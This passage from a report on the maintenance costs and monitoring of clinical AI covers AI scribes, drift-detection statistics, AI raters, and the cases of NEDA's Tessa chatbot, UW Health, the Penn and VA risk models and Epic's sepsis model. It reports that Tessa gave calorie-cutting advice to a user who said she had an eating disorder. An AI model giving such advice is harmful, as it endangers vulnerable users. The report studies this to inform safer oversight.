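How a hospital installs a tool also affects who does the extra work. In one English region, AI scribes built into the electronic health record needed templates and validation work, which raises F. Standalone scribes were easier to start using, but clinicians had to copy the text across by hand, which raises v. A practice without IT staff will probably choose the standalone product, and each clinician will then spend a little time copying text at every consultation.

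Monitoring also creates work when it finds a problem. UW Health in Wisconsin monitored its AI scribe with dashboards and a weekly review. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in its documentation fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed, redesigned the template and retrained clinicians. If UW Health had budgeted only for the dashboards, it would have known about the fault but been unable to fix it. Wang and Wang add that the cost of monitoring has to be weighed against the cost of an unnoticed decline.

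AI doesn't always add review work. A German study followed ophthalmology staff for 12 months, comparing those who used an AI documentation assistant with a control group. The AI users documented more efficiently, senior physicians continued to review the documents, and the study found no significant difference between the groups in how revision work changed over time. The hospital did not assign staff to the groups at random, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small increase in revision work. But the study shows why an organisation should count only the review that AI adds, leaving out the time a senior physician spends on letters they would have read anyway.

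### Work, labour value and cash

Wang and Wang distinguish three levels of evidence about cost. The first is observed work, such as nurses correcting drafts. The second is the value of that labour, estimated from hours and wages or from what else the staff could have done. The third is cash that actually leaves a budget. All 12 deployments provided evidence of work or of someone's responsibility for it. Only the Taiwanese study valued the labour. Only that study and the report on the Southeast Asian chatbot gave any information about spending, and both accounts were partial.

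The value of staff time is not the same as a change in an organisation's spending. When an AI tool saves a nurse ten minutes, the hospital spends the same on wages unless it can reduce overtime or staffing. The Taiwanese researchers therefore did not count the value of the saved hours as a budget saving. Similarly, the invented clinic's 150 hours of upkeep are worth US$7,500, but that amount won't appear in the accounts if the manager works those hours in the evenings without extra pay. An under-resourced organisation can put a great deal of effort into upkeep and not notice the cost until the person doing it leaves.

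The distinction also makes FLARE's break-even point less reliable. The saving of CAD 54.65 a patient is clinicians' time valued at wage rates, while hosting and the engineer's salary are cash costs. A hospital with 5,000 cases would have a calculated net saving of CAD 84,900 a year. But unless it used the saved time to cut staffing costs or take on more paid work, it would have CAD 188,000 less cash each year.

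Formal economic studies often leave out upkeep too. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported implementation costs. Omitting operating costs can make a tool look affordable for a hospital that could buy it but couldn't afford to maintain it.

Wang and Wang decline to give a general cost figure because there is so little evidence on cash costs. Hospitals differ in their wages, infrastructure and contracts, and many don't separate spending on AI from their other IT spending. They also chose reports that described burdens, so the 12 deployments aren't evidence of how common those burdens are. Wang and Wang's search records are incomplete, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study. The evidence supports the conclusion that people keep working on AI tools after launch, and it identifies many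 of those people, but it isn't enough to justify a rule such as "budget 20% of the purchase price each year".

The evidence on cost is weakest for retiring an AI tool. The Southeast Asian hospital launched its chatbot in December 2023 and discontinued it in February 2025, after low use and overlap with other systems prompted a review of its costs and benefits. The report on the chatbot does not give the cost of shutting it down. Wang and Wang also cite a survey of staff at several NHS sites after the removal of an AI tool for chest X-rays. Staff described a logistical burden, but only 21.4% of those invited replied, and the survey did not estimate the cost of that burden.

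Wang and Wang propose that each hospital measure its own costs during a pilot. The hospital would record how long the task took before AI, how much time staff now spend on review, training and IT support, and what it pays for licences and hosting. A named person would be accountable for each item. No study has yet shown that this approach leads to better decisions. A charity or small firm could keep the same records, and would need to, because none of the cost figures above comes from either kind of organisation.

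### Budgets and expertise

Large hospitals have also found upkeep hard to predict. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer was finding the maintenance costs of clinical AI "far higher" than expected. The clinic has more than 500 AI models (*5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*, Becker's Hospital Review). The remark is evidence of under-budgeting at one of the best-resourced hospitals in the United States, but it compares costs only with Mayo's own expectations, so a small clinic can't use it to set a budget.

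Other executives also give few figures. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it increased the cost of care by 20%, a hypothetical figure. An interviewee in Becker's Hospital Review's *The hidden cost of AI for hospitals* counted workflow, training, accuracy problems and evaluation by data scientists among the hidden costs, and said a tool's real return also depends on maintenance.

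TidalHealth, a regional health system in Maryland, has started to track its AI spending. In Becker's Hospital Review's *1 health system’s method for making AI financially sustainable*, TidalHealth's Mark Weisman describes a committee that plans to review this spending each year. Scribes and similar tools were the largest category. TidalHealth was not yet measuring the return on that money.

The NIST report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues contains no cost figures, but participants in its workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that requiring a human in the process raises the cost further. They expected monitoring to be especially expensive for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. The report also cites a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by deploying a slightly weaker model because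 people can monitor it more easily. Computing bills show only part of the cost, since they omit the labour around the system.

Administration can add delays as well as expense. One participant described waiting months for permission to run studies that were formally exempt from full ethical review, and months more for a new employee to start. A small organisation may have fewer layers of approval, but it has fewer people to do the work while it waits.

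The shortage of qualified staff is probably harder on small organisations, because expertise is a fixed cost and is hard to buy in small amounts. A hospital with 30 AI tools can spread one data scientist's salary across them, but a clinic whose only AI tool is a scribe would have to pay the whole salary for that one tool. The clinic could pay a consultant for a few days a year, but someone on its staff would still need to know what to ask for and what to do with the results. One workshop participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and trust its tools too much.

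## How long does a small organisation take to notice a failing tool?

An organisation can have the money, staff and will to monitor its AI and still take more than a year to notice that a tool has got worse. A clinic that sees few patients with a disease has few chances to catch its tool missing a case, and results from only a few cases can look good or bad by luck. The evidence in this section comes from large hospitals, universities and technology companies. The small clinics and the charity in the calculations are invented.

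### Sensitivity, false alarms and power

A screening tool flags patients who may have a disease so that a clinician can examine them. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, so at 90% sensitivity it misses one in ten of them.

A clinic that tests whether a tool's sensitivity has fallen can raise a false alarm or miss a real fall. The false alarm rate is the chance that the test indicates a fall when there hasn't been one. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a real fall of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses one such fall in five. The clinic can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it then needs more cases to keep the same power.

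In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that health organisations should monitor AI using tests with error rates stated in advance. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. The calculation below has the same form as one of their proposed tests, which checks whether a tool still performs at or above a set minimum.

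### A screening tool that gets worse

Suppose the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The standard formula for the number of cases the clinic needs is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here n counts only patients who really have the disease and for whom the clinic has a reference answer. The old sensitivity, p₀, is 0.9 and the new one, p₁, is 0.8. The value of z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate ("one-sided" means that the test looks only for a fall, not for an improvement). The value of z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

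n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

The clinic would raise the alarm if the tool missed 12 or more of the 69 cases. A tool that still had 90% sensitivity would miss that many about 4% of the time, and a tool with 80% sensitivity would do so about 75% of the time. That 75% power is a little below the target because the formula is approximate, so a strict test would need somewhat more than 69 cases.

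If 5% of patients have the disease, the clinic has to screen about 1,380 people to find 69 true cases. At 100 patients a month, that takes nearly 14 months. The table shows how the delay changes with the size of the fall and the number of patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Patients screened | One clinic (100 a month) | Twenty such clinics pooled | Network (5,000 a month) |
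|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 | over 4 years | 11 weeks | 1 month |
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 | nearly 14 months | 3 weeks | 8 days |
| 70% | 20 | 400 | 4 months | 6 days | 2 days |
| 60% | 10 | 200 | 2 months | 3 days | 1 day |

A small clinic will notice fairly soon if its tool's performance collapses, but a modest decline can go undetected for longer than the contract lasts. Detection takes longer for rarer diseases. At 1% prevalence, the clinic would need 6,900 patients, or almost six years, to detect the fall to 80%.

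These times are also optimistic, because they hold only if the clinic starts counting on the day the tool gets worse and learns each patient's true condition at once. If the tool gets worse halfway through a test, the earlier cases hide part of the decline. If the clinic checks the tool against biopsy results that take three months to arrive, the delay grows by three months.

While the clinic collects its 69 cases, the tool misses about seven more of them than it would have before. A large network collects enough data faster, but it also has about seven extra misses in that time. Twenty small clinics that each test alone have about 140 extra misses between them, which is a strong argument for institutions that pool their data.

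Testing a tool every month and stopping at the first bad result can mislead a clinic. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, the clinic would have about an even chance of a false alarm within 14 separate tests. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, explain that ordinary tests no longer guarantee their stated false alarm rate when an analyst checks the results repeatedly. They describe sequential tests that do, which would let the clinic check after every case and stop early if the evidence was strong.

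A small organisation can't rely on complaints to reveal a failing tool. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to show that a count of incidents gives a failure rate only if one also knows how many chances there were for an incident to happen. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The small clinic sees about 60 true cases a year, and a patient whose disease the tool missed may not yet know there is anything to complain about.

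### The patients the tool cleared

The 69 true cases must include those the tool missed, which are among the patients it cleared. If the clinic follows up only flagged patients, it will know only about the cases the tool caught, so sensitivity will look like 100% however bad the tool becomes. The only clue would be a drop from about 4.5 confirmed cases a month to 4, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

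Missed cases are also hard to find by sampling. Suppose the tool correctly clears nine in ten healthy people, so that it clears about 86 patients a month. At 90% sensitivity, about one in 170 of the cleared patients has the disease, and at 80% about one in 87. A clinician who re-examined 50 cleared patients at random would probably find no missed case even after sensitivity fell to 80%, although a sample that small can catch more common faults.

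High overall agreement can hide a failing tool. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an automated reviewer agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. They recommend that clinicians regularly review a random sample of unflagged cases.

The clinic could instead have clinicians examine all 1,380 patients independently. They would catch most of the tool's misses, but the tool would save them no work.

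### Tools that write text

Volume matters less when a reviewer can learn something from every output. The five-clinician clinic with the AI scribe produces 20,000 notes a year. Fox and colleagues audited commercial scribes and found a verified failure in 31% of notes. To detect a rise to 41% with the same error rates as before, the clinic would need to review about 138 notes, which it writes in under three days. If it reviewed one note in twenty, as Ekstrom suggests, reaching 138 would take about seven weeks. Most of that delay comes from the shortage of reviewers' time.

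Rare faults still take years to notice. If a dangerous error went from one in 1,000 notes to two, the clinic would have to review about 8,000 notes to detect the change. Reviewing one note in twenty, it would take eight years to get through that many.

A legal-aid charity that uses AI to translate 40 letters a month has too few letters and too few reviewers to notice a failing tool quickly. If serious mistranslations doubled from 2% to 4% of letters, a bilingual caseworker would have to check about 390 letters to notice the change, which would mean checking every letter for nearly ten months.

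### Choosing which cases to check

Researchers often call reference answers "labels" and describe a test as label-efficient if it needs fewer of them. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) considers an analyst who has plenty of easy-to-get data about every case but can obtain only a fixed number of labels. The test therefore selects the cases whose labels are likely to be most informative. Dolin and colleagues suggest, for example, running several models on the same cases and labelling those with the least certain predictions.

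Checking mostly hard cases would overstate a tool's error rate unless the analyst corrected for it, because hard cases contain more errors than typical ones. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, describes a method that sorts cases into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, and weights the results to correct for the imbalance. Marsigli proves that, under mild conditions, this combination gives more precise estimates than either sorting or weighted sampling alone for the same number of labels. The gains may shrink if the initial guess about where the errors lie is badly wrong.

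This could save the screening clinic a great deal of labour. If most missed patients have scores just below the tool's threshold, clinicians could concentrate on patients in that range and check far fewer than 1,380 people. But someone still has to supply each label, and even if the clinic could identify every true case without effort, it would wait nearly 14 months for 69 patients with the disease to arrive.

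Tests for changed inputs can reveal some problems earlier because they use data from all 100 patients a month. They might detect a new camera or an older population within weeks. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the patients or their data have changed, and then whether the tool's performance has declined.

Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial in a working clinic. It leaves the shortage of labels as an open problem and excludes language models, so it would not help the clinic monitor its scribe.

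### Five models that check a sixth

Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested ensemble monitoring, a way to check a commercial tool without access to its internal workings or reference answers for each new case. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, they trained five models with different designs to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The system runs each scan through all five and counts how many agree with the commercial tool. The radiologist can be more confident in the tool's answer when agreement is strong, and has reason to look again when it is weak.

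The researchers tried it on 2,919 scans. The FDA-cleared commercial tool was wrong on 592 of them. At least one of the five models disagreed with the tool on 454 of those errors. All five agreed with its wrong answer on the other 138, nearly a quarter of the errors. These were mostly scans with very faint bleeds or with features that looked like bleeding.

The warnings' value also depended on how common bleeding was. When 30% of patients had a bleed, warnings on scans the tool had cleared could improve accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5% prevalence, close to the rate among Stanford's outpatients, the improvement was only 0.41% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%. The method was therefore least useful for cleared patients at low prevalence, the group that includes the small screening clinic's missed cases.

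The team trained the five models on 18,370 labelled scans and found that the benefit of more data levelled off at around 10,000. A clinic with 100 scans a month would need more than eight years to collect 10,000. In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the method may be out of reach for institutions with little capacity, because it needs labelled data for each use. They conclude that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions".

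The 2025 study also suggests that a change in the average level of agreement from one month to the next could be a sign of drift. Tracking this average might suit small clinics better because every scan contributes to it, so they wouldn't have to wait for 69 true cases. The researchers have not yet shown how quickly or reliably this works.

### AI raters

An AI rater, also called an AI judge, is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. It suits tools that write text, because there is no single correct paragraph to compare the output with.

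The strongest result for a small, inexpensive rater comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested one on a virtual assistant that answers surgical patients' questions. Two physicians independently reviewed 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help where necessary. The rater, which ran on Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash model, sorted the exchanges into the same four categories the physicians used and matched them on 93.1%. It missed 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered wrong and flagged 50 of the 928 good ones.

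The rater depended on a lot of work by Mayo staff. Before the test, two physicians wrote 132 practice questions, which the team used to refine the rater's instructions. Mayo also supplied approved clinical guidance for it to grade against. A small clinic could run the same rater without this work, but it wouldn't know how often the rater was wrong. It couldn't rely on Mayo's 93% either, since agreement with experts may vary with the task, model, prompt and criteria, as *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out.

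AI raters are much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. They measured how often eight designs of rater gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Physicians may not share this weakness. They caught omissions about as often as other errors in another planted-error study that the paper cites.

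The researchers think the question "is anything missing?" works poorly because it gives a model no text to check. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The version that found the most omissions caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. But the thresholds they set on their own test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes, so a clinic would have to set new ones using its own notes.

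A clinic that knows its rater's error rates can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate. In its simplest form, the correction is

true error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of errors caught − false positive rate)

The Mayo rater caught 90.2% of wrong answers and flagged 5.4% of good ones. If it later flagged 40% of answers, the estimated error rate would be (0.40 − 0.054) / (0.902 − 0.054), or about 41%. The clinic needs reference answers to measure the 90.2% and 5.4% rates, and it has to measure them again when they change.

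An AI rater also needs upkeep, and its scores may change without notice. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that an update to the underlying model creates a new rater even if the product keeps its name. If clinicians start to disagree with the rater more often, the cause could be a change in the rater, the scribe or the mix of patients. To tell these apart, the team recommends regularly re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded, and having clinicians review fresh cases. They also propose cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from expected performance until the total crosses a threshold. In a review they cite, 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI raters had no validation by human experts.

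### An audit for less than fifty cents

ModelAuditor is the cheapest of these methods to run, at less than US$0.50 per audit. Kuhn and Buettner built this AI agent on a language model and describe it in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025). The user describes how and where a medical imaging model will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which measures of performance matter and which changes in conditions are realistic, such as dimmer lighting, blur or compressed image files. The agent applies those changes to sample images, measures how far performance falls and writes a report with suggested remedies. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop.

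In one test, the user described a plan to use a melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. The agent found that modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. In other tests, the researchers retrained models using the agent's suggestions and recovered 15–25% of the performance lost to new conditions.

ModelAuditor is an agent that works only with imaging models, so it can't audit an AI scribe. It needs the model itself and a labelled set of images, and a clinic that buys a commercial product usually has neither. Its main remedy is retraining, which only the developer can do. It simulates failures before deployment and does not detect them afterwards. Kuhn and Buettner say continuous monitoring is still necessary because no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete.

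Someone also has to read the report critically. The agent told users that the melanoma classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half.

### If AI becomes cheap enough to do the checking

AI models are improving quickly and cost little to run, so it's reasonable to expect them to do most of this work soon. The Mayo study supports this. If physicians had read only the 372 answers that the rater flagged, they would have had 71% less to read and still seen nine in ten of the wrong answers. A newer model might do better.

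Even a weak automated rater can reveal a trend if it checks every note. Suppose omissions rise from 15% to 25% of the small clinic's notes. A rater that catches 36.9% of them and wrongly flags 6.2% of complete notes would go from flagging about 11% of notes to about 14%. Detecting that change would take about 680 notes, according to the formula used for the screening tool. The clinic writes that many in under two weeks, but no clinician there has time to read them all. Automation may therefore remove most of the delay in noticing common faults in heavily used tools that write text, provided the rater's own error rates stay the same.

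Using a model to check for errors is less promising for the screening tool than for the note-taking tool. A good enough model could find omissions in a note as well as a physician could, by comparing the note with the recording of the consultation. But confirming whether a cleared patient has the disease often requires a biopsy, another scan or the passage of time, and no model can get that information from the original image. All five Stanford models endorsed a wrong answer on 138 scans, which shows the risk of treating agreement between models as a reference answer.

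Automation can make some reference answers cheaper to collect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that lets clinicians record whether they agree with the AI, and the correct label, during routine use. Where radiologists read every scan, both methods include scans the tool cleared.

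But the language model may misread a report, and a radiologist who has already seen the AI's answer isn't an independent check on it. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Experts also disagree with each other when AI hasn't influenced them. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that two physicians commonly differ by 30–40% or more when rating the same outputs. They still consider expert-created answers essential for validating AI raters.

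An organisation also needs someone with the authority to act on a warning. A practice manager may receive the alert but be unable to tell five clinicians to stop using their scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what result will trigger a return to the previous version, and confirming that the fallback is safe. An organisation that bought its tool may have no previous version to return to, so it might have to do the work by hand, with staff who have since taken on other duties.

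Someone then has to find time to investigate and repair the fault. The Mayo rater produced 372 flags in about five months, or roughly 17 a week. For each one, a person would have to decide whether the answer was wrong, whether the patient needed a call, and whether the fault was in the assistant, its instructions or the guidance it relied on. UW Health had staff who could repair the template fault that its weekly review found. A small clinic with a cheap rater could learn of a similar fault within days and then wait months for its vendor to fix it.

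## Does neglected upkeep cause harm?

A faulty tool can go unnoticed for a year without hurting anyone. To show that neglected upkeep causes harm, a case must meet three conditions. The tool must have got worse after launch, or stayed bad when a fix was available. Ordinary upkeep must have been capable of preventing or catching the fault. The fault must also have hurt someone. None of the cases below, which come from one US charity and several large US health systems, clearly meets all three conditions.

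### The Tessa chatbot

From February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a free chatbot called Tessa on its website. Tessa took users through Body Positive, a programme of eight text conversations meant to prevent eating disorders. University psychologists developed it with NEDA funding, and the company X2AI (later Cass) ran the software. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes one of the psychologists, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis, as saying that her team had scripted every reply because AI wasn't ready for these users.

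In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and "begin to pivot" to Tessa. The helpline had served nearly 70,000 people the year before, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the charity had never intended Tessa as a replacement.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard about the closure in May and tried the chatbot, Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, she had told it that she had an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice from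 Tessa. A NEDA vice-president called Maxwell's post "a flat out lie", then apologised when Maxwell shared screenshots. Morris (2023) noted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* that NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a week after the helpline plan became public.

NEDA and Cass disagree about how Tessa, a scripted chatbot, came to give diet advice. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, which let Tessa compose new replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. A contract that required notice of updates might have prevented the dispute.

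Rauws had earlier seemed less sure of the cause. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes him as still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced the advice. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft didn't know either. Rauws told HuffPost, for *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), that traffic had surged by 600% and that some users had been trying to trick the chatbot. He thanked those who had tested it out of concern, and apologised. Maxwell began with an ordinary question, so trickery isn't needed to explain the answers she got, though some people may well have tried to trick Tessa. According to Futurism, Rauws later told *The Wall Street Journal* that Tessa had "performed really well" in most cases and had encouraged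 users to consult their healthcare provider.

NEDA had at least one earlier warning. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Somebody quickly removed the wording. Rauws says it came from the script, not generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023, months before Maxwell's conversation, NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had already seen Tessa give an answer outside its guidelines and could have asked where it came from.

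### What it would have cost to check Tessa

The psychologists had already shown how to monitor Tessa in little staff time. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how seven of them and their students read the transcripts of 2,409 users before the launch on NEDA's website. Reading the roughly 157,000 messages took at most 60 hours over six months, in addition to eight one-hour meetings and time spent on repairs. They recommended regular review even for a finished programme, because a later change could introduce new faults.

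Thompson told VentureBeat that about 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been "off messaging", or roughly 25 messages (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). At about 2,600 messages an hour, one person could have read all 25,000 in about ten hours, or a random sample of 3,000 in a little over an hour. That sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one bad message, though the chance would be lower if the bad messages were concentrated in a few conversations, as they probably were. An even quicker check would have been to ask the chatbot, Tessa, ten questions about dieting every month.

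Tessa is therefore a better example of neglected upkeep than of unaffordable upkeep. Thompson said NEDA's resources were limited, but an hour or two a month is little for an organisation that had been running a national helpline. It's unclear whether anyone kept reading transcripts after the launch, or whether NEDA and Cass each assumed the other was doing it.

Tessa's early faults don't explain the calorie targets, though some critics think it was a poor tool from the start. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it used an AI algorithm to choose among replies, and that its early replies were sometimes inappropriate. Chan and colleagues report several such replies. When one user set herself the healthy-eating goal "Don't eat", Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The team changed the reply to a neutral one, which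 still didn't address the goal. But choosing the wrong scripted reply is a different fault from composing a diet plan, and the team found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 user comments it reviewed.

How NEDA used the chatbot is a stronger rival explanation. The psychologists designed Body Positive for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and they screened out recruits who appeared to have one already. NEDA put the chatbot on a public website where people with eating disorders look for help, then promoted it as the helpline closed. This made the diet advice more likely to reach someone it could seriously hurt, though it didn't cause the chatbot to give that advice.

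Nobody outside NEDA and Cass can tell how many people that was. Thompson told VentureBeat the chatbot had 5,289 users in total, but told Gizmodo it had more than 2,500. Maxwell and Conason, who made the advice public, were professionals trying the chatbot out. Maxwell has said she doesn't believe she would be alive if she had used it while she was ill. Her statement makes harm to other users plausible, but the press accounts don't describe any user who followed the advice.

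### How UW Health found its template fault

UW Health caught and repaired a fault in its note template. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how 20 clinicians there began using an AI scribe between June and October 2024. Their old template had automatically listed every diagnosis they entered during a visit, which reminded them to support each one in the note. The implementation team left the list out of the new template to keep it simple, expecting the AI's text to cover the diagnoses. The omission caused diagnosis-code accuracy to fall from 79% to 35%.

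Some diagnoses on the visit list now had no support in the note, which gives an insurer a reason to refuse payment. Others were in the note but not on the list, or were coded less specifically than the patient's condition justified. The team put the list back, retrained the clinicians and changed the training for new users, and accuracy returned to 80%. Because the team made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy was due to the template and how much to weak training.

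Reviewers found the fault by manually checking records of 797 visits across 17 clinicians. UW Health also had a dashboard and an automated test for drift, which tracked time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and how often clinicians used the scribe. Around the time of the template change, time spent on notes rose by an average of 0.43 hours a day (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.91). The intervals for the other two measures also included zero. A manager who saw only these results couldn't have distinguished the problem from chance variation, and none of the three measures tracked whether the codes were right.

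Professional coders spent 598 hours on this kind of diagnosis review over the whole project, about four times as long as the invented clinic's manager spends on all upkeep in a year. Afshar and colleagues considered that workload unsustainable for the larger trial that followed, so they built an automated coder on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It found only 66% of the codes the professionals found, but its overall compliance scores rose and fell almost exactly with theirs.

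Wang and Wang count the episode as evidence that monitoring protects value, but they warn against treating a fall of that size as typical. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the main risk was to insurance claims. Afshar and colleagues, some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, report no harm to patients and trace the fault to the record system's template, not the AI. If nobody had checked, refused claims might have revealed the problem some months later.

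UW Health's staff also caused the fault while setting up the tool. When Chan and colleagues worked with Tessa, a new reminder message similarly stopped users from unsubscribing. An organisation that changes its tools often but never rechecks them could be worse off than one that leaves them alone.

### Two risk models in the pandemic

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to predict which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompt their oncologists to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study of the decline, told the outlet that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have that discussion. Some patients may have had chemotherapy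 they would have declined after such a conversation.

The Penn case comes closer to patient harm than the UW Health case, but it wasn't neglect, because Penn was checking its model. More frequent checks might have shortened the decline, but checking takes time. In one example reported by KFF Health News, Stanford needed 115 hours of work over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that pace, a model could drift again before the hospital finished its audit report.

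Parikh also worked on a much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). It examined a model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to rank more than five million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic. But between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives.

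Nearly all of this decline would have happened even if the model had ranked patients as well as before. The researchers counted the riskiest tenth of patients as flagged, whatever the overall level of risk. Over the same period, the share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, perhaps partly because people avoided hospitals. In 2016, the flagged tenth contained 48.4% of those patients. If it had still contained 48.4% in 2020, the share of correct flags would have been

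0.484 × 2.97% / 10% ≈ 14.4%

which is almost the same as the 14.3% that Kolla and colleagues observed. Flagging fewer patients would have reduced the false positives, but it would also have missed more of the people who needed help.

The study measured the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care, a quality statistic, but not whether any veteran's health suffered. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who received the care, the proportion who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%. Officials looking only at the overall share would not have seen that the mix of patients had changed.

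### A sepsis model that was weak from the start

Epic, the medical records vendor, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations and found 0.65. Individual evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

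These results show that the model worked less well at other hospitals than at the vendor's test sites, not that it got worse over time. A hospital could have discovered this through local validation in the first month. Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent skill came from the doctor.

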